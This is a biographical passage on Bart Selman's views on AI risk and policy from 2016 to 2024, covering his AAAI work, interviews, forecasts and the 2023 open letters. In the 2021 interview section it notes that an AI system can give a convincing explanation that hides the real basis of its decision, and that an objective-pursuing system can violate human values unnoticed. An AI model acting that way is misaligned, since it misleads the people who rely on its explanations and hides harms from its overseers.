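In August 2016 the University of California, Berkeley, announced the Center for Human-Compatible AI, led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It aims to ensure that AI systems act in line with human values. Selman joined as a co-principal investigator. Open Philanthropy (2016), the main funder, also lists his Cornell colleague Joseph Halpern, Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan, Tom Griffiths and Michael Wellman, who had served on the 2009 panel. In Steele (2016), *Teaching human values to artificial intelligences*, Selman said that robotic systems must "actually know about human ethics and human values". Steele asked, among other questions, whether a self-driving car should protect its owner at the expense of other drivers.

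In *How UC Berkeley's New Center Could Prevent a Military A.I. Apocalypse*, Carmichael asked Selman what the likeliest AI catastrophe was, and Selman named an arms race in autonomous weapons between hostile countries. He hoped governments would limit such weapons as they had limited biological ones, and said many researchers considered the risk manageable.

Starting in April 2016, Selman also ran workshops with Russell, the ethicist Wendell Wallach and the legal scholar Gary Marchant to bring AI researchers together with people who study ethics, law and accidents. Wallach and colleagues report that many AI researchers disliked that speculation about AGI had driven the new interest in safety. They thought the speculation frightened the public, and asked whether basic safety research could grow without it.

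In January 2017 Selman returned to Asilomar for another Future of Life Institute conference, which produced 23 principles for AI. Sam Harris' *Superintelligence* (2017) lists him on the conference's superintelligence panel with Musk, Russell, Bostrom and Ray Kurzweil. Eight years earlier, he and Horvitz had cited Kurzweil's writings as the best expression of the utopian view that their panel doubted.

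Selman signed the principles and explained why in Conn (2017), *Bart Selman Interview*. One principle warns against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI capabilities. He agreed, saying that earlier bursts of progress had stalled but nobody should count on this one stalling too. This was a clear departure from 2009, when the panel wanted to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely.

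Selman said he was "quite certain it's not zero" when discussing catastrophic risk. He thought even a small probability justified serious work because the harm could be so great, but that only part of the research community should take it on. In the short term, he worried more about people overestimating machines. For example, a pedestrian may assume that an approaching self-driving car will brake at the last moment when it has not detected them. He still wanted AI development to continue, saying "It's not something we should stop."

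That May, Selman gave the first Ada Lovelace lecture at Leiden University. He predicted that a phone in 2035 would give its user access to computing power comparable to that of a human brain, according to Universiteit Leiden's *Mobile phone in 2035 as powerful as our brains* (2017). This extends the hardware argument from his 2015 slides, but one of his own examples shows the argument's limits. He compared Deep Blue's computing power to that of a mouse's brain, yet Deep Blue could play chess and a mouse can't, because what a machine can do depends on its program as well as its speed. He also called technological unemployment unpreventable and thought Europe might be better prepared for it than the United States, because some European countries were experimenting with forms of basic income.

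Selman predicted in Creighton (2018), *Machine Reasoning and the Rise of Artificial General Intelligences*, that machines would still be "very much lacking in understanding" in ten years, but would probably have the knowledge of a young adult in twenty or thirty, which would be 2038 to 2048. His grant proposal had described a "general consensus" that human-level AI was one or two decades away, or about 2025 to 2035. The two forecasts may not conflict, because the proposal referred to human-level performance "on a range of cognitive tasks", a less demanding standard than a young adult's general knowledge. But if most researchers did agree on the earlier dates, Selman's forecast was more cautious than theirs.

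## AAAI president and public positions on AI, 2019 to 2026

By autumn 2018 Selman was president-elect of AAAI. He and the association's president, Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California, had begun to plan the next 20 years of American AI research. Their main proposal was publicly funded AI facilities that universities, companies and government could share, and Selman was still arguing for it in 2024.

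### The research roadmap

The project belonged to the Computing Community Consortium, which brings computing researchers together to agree on long-range goals and present them to funders. It ran three workshops (Douglas, *CCC @ AAAS 2020*, 2020). One dealt with combining separate AI skills in a single system, another with how people and machines could work together, and another with making learning more reliable and less dependent on huge amounts of data. The organisers also held a town hall at AAAI's annual meeting, according to the consortium's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*. The consortium reported in *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for AI Research in the US is Released* (2019) that more than 100 researchers took part over about a year.

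Gil and Selman (2019), in *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US*, proposed a national AI infrastructure made up of:

- open collections of datasets, software and test facilities
- research competitions that build on one another over several years
- research centres spanning several universities, with ten years of funding for about 100 faculty, 200 engineers and 500 students
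- laboratories in working settings such as hospitals, homes and schools, where AI researchers would work alongside about 100 specialists in the field concerned

They argued that universities could no longer do the experiments the field needed. Companies had the data, computers and engineers, and were hiring away many faculty, but mostly wanted practical results soon. Funding for the new facilities was to be in addition to existing research grants.

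Selman gave a more political reason in his 2021 interview with the Future of Life Institute. He didn't want a few big private companies to do all the research, and thought that shared data and computing would let other groups build tools that suited them. He also wanted outsiders to examine the leading systems, and regretted that researchers could not probe AlphaZero. Shared computers would not have made that possible, because only DeepMind could give outsiders access to AlphaZero.

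Douglas notes that the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic research, cited the roadmap in a 2019 call for proposals for national AI institutes. Selman presented the roadmap in Seattle in February 2020 and predicted that by about 2030, $1,000 would buy computing power and storage to match a human brain. He also delivered Gil's talk on AI in science because she could not attend. She expected AI systems to reproduce major published findings on their own by 2030, work as research assistants by 2035, and perhaps co-author papers by 2040.

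### President of AAAI

Selman succeeded Gil in 2020 and served until 2022, when Francesca Rossi of IBM took over. He told the Future of Life Institute that AAAI had become more active in advising policymakers in Washington. Part of its message was that they should not miss the benefits of AI, which he thought received too little attention compared with the risks.

AAAI also began asking researchers who submitted papers to write what Selman called an impact statement, which considered the possible effects of their work on society. This left the researchers to judge their own work. He thought grant proposals should also address these effects.

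When his interviewer, Lucas Perry, asked whether research on existential risk belonged at AAAI, Selman said it did and he would encourage it. He had not personally seen any such paper, although the association received around 10,000 submissions. He had seen more change in teaching and hiring. Five years earlier, he said, nobody had thought of mentioning ethics to computer science students, but now job candidates were giving talks on alignment.

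### The 2021 interview

Selman set out his views most fully in that interview, published in May 2021. He thought AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, was perhaps 20 to 25 years away. He expected researchers to build specialised systems for more and more tasks and gradually merge them until one system could do a thousand different tasks.

He was confident that this would work because of the success of neural networks. An artificial neuron is a drastic simplification of a real one, and many researchers had thought it too simple to capture what happens in the brain, but large networks of them performed very well. That showed the simplification was good enough for the tasks networks had already mastered. Selman expected the same to be true of the rest of human thought, though he allowed that some aspect of it might prove impossible to model.

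He was less sure that a superintelligence would surpass people at everything. It would easily win at chess and find mathematical proofs, but it might have no better answer to income inequality than a human politician. Perry objected that a mind able to simulate 10,000 human minds should be ahead in every field. Selman replied that some problems might be just as hard for it as for people. Perry then suggested that this was because chess has a fixed goal, while people disagree about what a policy on inequality should achieve.

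This fits awkwardly with Selman's hope that AI would improve government. He said people tend to reduce a policy to one or two issues, while a machine could weigh the ten or twenty that matter. He also hoped AI could help people with opposing moral views understand each other. The two positions are compatible if machines work out the consequences of each policy and people still choose which policy to adopt.

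Selman also expected some form of consciousness to emerge in AI. Drawing on his old field, knowledge representation, he argued that an intelligent system among others has to know what it knows, what it doesn't know and what the others know. He thought this kind of reflection was connected to consciousness. Perry suggested that consciousness and self-models might not always occur together, since he could imagine a being that is aware of a green wall but has no model of itself. Selman agreed that this was possible, but said he would be a little surprised if a system capable of such reflection were not conscious.

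#### Alignment and single objectives

Selman considered alignment a real and fundamental problem. A system learning to pursue an objective may violate human values in the process, and a researcher who measures only the objective will not notice. But he thought people working on alignment sometimes skipped the question of whose values a system should follow. People disagree deeply even within one country, including about principles he would have expected everyone to share. He had no method for settling such disagreements.

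One of his examples was the Sokoban network that solved extremely hard puzzles but, by his account, had no general concept of a corner. He also cited machine translation, predicting that researchers would find that translation networks understood "next to nothing" about the texts they translated.

Selman gave social media as his example of harm that had already happened. The program behind a video feed can be very simple. It shows a clip to some users, spreads it further if they watch it and drops it if they don't. Maximising viewing time helped spread fake news, which he said nobody had expected. The problem went unnoticed for a while because users had personal feeds and couldn't see what others were shown.

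The Sokoban and social media examples illustrate different failures, however. The Sokoban network had the goal its designers wanted but lacked knowledge that more training might supply. The video feed worked as its owners wanted but harmed other people. Selman recognised that a better algorithm would not be enough to fix the feed, and said that governments, companies and the public would have to find a solution together.

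For AI systems in general, he suggested training for several objectives and then checking what knowledge a system uses to meet them. He warned against trusting their explanations. European policymakers had discussed a right to an explanation for AI decisions about people, but Selman said a system could easily produce a convincing explanation that never mentioned gender or race, whatever the real basis of its decision.

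#### Profit and regulation

Selman worried that AI would become so useful and profitable that companies would treat alignment as secondary. He expected commercial pressure to help in some industries. Makers of self-driving cars, for example, need them to be safe because nobody will accept dangerous ones. Social networks might need regulation, since they can profit from spreading falsehoods. He admitted he had no good solution for finance, where firms keep their trading programs secret and may be creating risks that nobody else knows about.

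Selman thought the biggest short-term risk was inequality. The companies with the best AI and the most data could gain such an advantage that most of the benefits would go to a small group of people.

#### Weapons and openness

Selman supported treaties to limit autonomous weapons and agreed in principle that a person should always make the decision to kill. But a defensive system may have only a fraction of a second to respond to an incoming aircraft, so he thought experts would have to judge each system's safeguards separately. He was hopeful about treaties because countries had managed nuclear weapons reasonably well, and because no government would want small groups to get autonomous weapons. He also thought negotiations would create channels for later agreements on other AI risks.

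The nuclear comparison is limited because civilian products use much of the same technology as autonomous weapons, as Selman had pointed out in 2015.

Selman wanted the United States and China to keep sharing research. He argued that both would gain from better health care, whichever country developed it, and that more researchers examining a system would find more of its problems. Perry objected that sharing the most advanced systems would bring AGI sooner and make it available to people who might misuse it. Selman accepted both points but still thought openness was safer overall because it allowed researchers to develop common standards, as they had in synthetic biology. He added that China and the United States were large enough to make rapid progress separately, so secrecy would not slow either down much.

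That reply deals better with rivalry between countries than with misuse. A small group that could never build an advanced system might still copy one, and Selman's own argument for weapons treaties depended on keeping dangerous systems away from such groups.

Perry also asked why anyone would share an invention that could make all later inventions by itself. Selman answered that science has no last invention, and that even a country far ahead in AI would have to take its rivals' nuclear weapons into account. His answer gives a leading country a reason to be cautious but little reason to share.

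### The 2022 presidential address

In his presidential address at AAAI's 2022 conference, Selman said the field was reuniting after years of specialisation, because deep learning was improving its other branches. According to AIhub, he took three examples from scientific discovery: his work on crystals, his Sokoban program, and Konev and Lisitsa's computer proof on the Erdős discrepancy problem, a question about balanced sequences of +1s and −1s.

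A stricter version of the problem Konev and Lisitsa solved can be done by hand. Suppose the running totals of all the terms, of every second term, of every third term and so on must stay between −1 and +1. After an even number of terms, each total is even, so it must be 0. For the total of all terms, this means terms 9 and 10 have opposite signs. For the total of every second term, it means terms 10 and 12 do, and for every third term, terms 9 and 12. Three terms can't all differ in sign when there are only two signs, so no sequence of 12 terms works.

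Konev and Lisitsa raised the limit from 1 to 2, which increases the greatest possible length from 11 terms to 1,160. Their proof ran to more than a billion steps. Selman called such results "incomprehensible truths" and predicted that machine-discovered results would add to human mathematics. People now understand part of this result, because in 2015 the mathematician Terence Tao proved that every such sequence eventually exceeds any limit. His proof shows that a greatest length exists for the limit of 2, but not that it is 1,160.

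Selman then compared a proof to a long plan in which every step has to fit the one before, as in Sokoban. He thought his group's combination of learning and search might discover algorithms or general mathematics if researchers could scale it up by a factor of 100 to 1,000. He stressed that this was still far off.

### How his forecasts have held up

Within a few years, machines began to discover new mathematics. In May 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose changes to a program and automatic tests to select the ones that work best. Like Selman's Sokoban program, it combines learning with search. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method uses. That July, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each achieved a gold-medal score by solving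 five of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

Selman correctly predicted the direction of progress but underestimated its speed. Gil had expected even slower progress, with AI systems pursuing hypotheses independently only by 2040. The Olympiad solutions were proofs in ordinary language that a person can read, unlike the billion-step calculation that was Selman's main example. Other systems, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so readers can verify those proofs without trusting the model, as they can with Konev and Lisitsa's.

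Selman's date for AGI now looks late, although nobody can yet say that it was wrong. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligent AI, a higher standard than AGI, exists by the end of 2027. That is more than a decade before the earliest date Selman had suggested. *AI 2027* is also a forecast, and describes one course of events that its authors found plausible.

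Selman had warned in 2021 that such dates were unreliable. He said he had learned never to claim that deep learning could not do something, because a few years later it usually could.

### Three public texts in 2023

In March 2023, a year after his presidency ended, Selman signed the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules for independent auditors to enforce. The letter also called for new regulators, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research. Selman's name is third on the institute's list of prominent signatories,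 after Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

He also signed a letter from 19 current, incoming and former presidents of AAAI, among them Gil, Kautz and Horvitz. They presented it as a "balanced perspective" and did not ask for a pause. They listed benefits in medicine, weather forecasting and materials, and risks such as errors, bias, loss of privacy, misuse and effects on jobs, but did not mention extinction or loss of control. They wanted governments to fund university research on large models and to regulate applications, and companies to give academics access to their systems. These last requests resemble those in the 2019 roadmap.

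On 30 May the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories. The organisers left out specific measures so that people who disagreed about them could still sign, according to *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* in The New York Times. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists Selman among the AI scientists who signed, together with Horvitz and David McAllester. The three had led the 2009 Asilomar panel and its subgroup on losing control of AI, which had wanted to reassure the public.

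The three texts do not contradict each other. The pause letter applied only to the most powerful new systems and explicitly exempted other AI development, so the university research that the AAAI presidents wanted could have continued. The sentence on extinction is compatible with a pause and with many other policies. The pause letter is more urgent than the AAAI presidents' letter, describing an "out-of-control race" rather than a promising technology whose problems researchers are already working on. Of the 19 AAAI presidents, only Selman appears in the Future of Life Institute's selection of prominent signatories.

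His support for a pause is harder to reconcile with his earlier statements. In 2017 he said AI development was not something to stop, and he ended the 2021 interview by warning against letting fear of the risks prevent useful work. A short pause limited to the largest systems fits both remarks, but it is unclear whether he saw it that way.

Selman gave a two-part interview to the podcast *Artificial Intelligence and You* that autumn. The podcast's summary of the first part covers common sense and his attempts to get ChatGPT to understand geometry. Its summary of the second part, episode *177* (2023), covers self-driving cars, language models and AI as a co-author of research papers. Neither summary mentions the letters. In a statement for the Future of Life Institute, Selman wrote that some research should go towards guarding against existential risks because nobody can fully understand the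 future path of AI. That would explain his support for the sentence on extinction better than his support for a pause.

Some people signed the pause letter without agreeing with it. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, emailed 143 people, mostly early signatories, and received 37 contributions. Almost none of the signatories who replied had much hope of a six-month pause. Many had signed to get the attention of regulators, developers or the public, and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi said he "disagreed with almost every line". The respondents may not be typical, and their answers do not show Selman's own reasons for signing. Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, observed that six months after the letter, companies had only sped up their adoption of AI.

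### The 2024 talk

In May 2024 Selman spoke to the National Science Board, which oversees the NSF. In his slides, *The State of AI*, he called large language models a "telescope for the human mind". Three years earlier he had stressed how little translation networks understood.

Selman argued mainly that universities needed shared AI resources as good as those of companies. Neural networks improved as they grew and learned from more good data, and companies owned the best ones. With shared resources, universities could use AI in science, engineering and health, and work on making it reliable, fair and safe. He suggested national models, which he called "ScienceGPT" and "EngineeringGPT", and asked whether public-private partnerships could provide them. He did not call for a pause in his slides, but he wanted AI research programmes to give particular attention to ethics, interpretability and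 compatibility with people.
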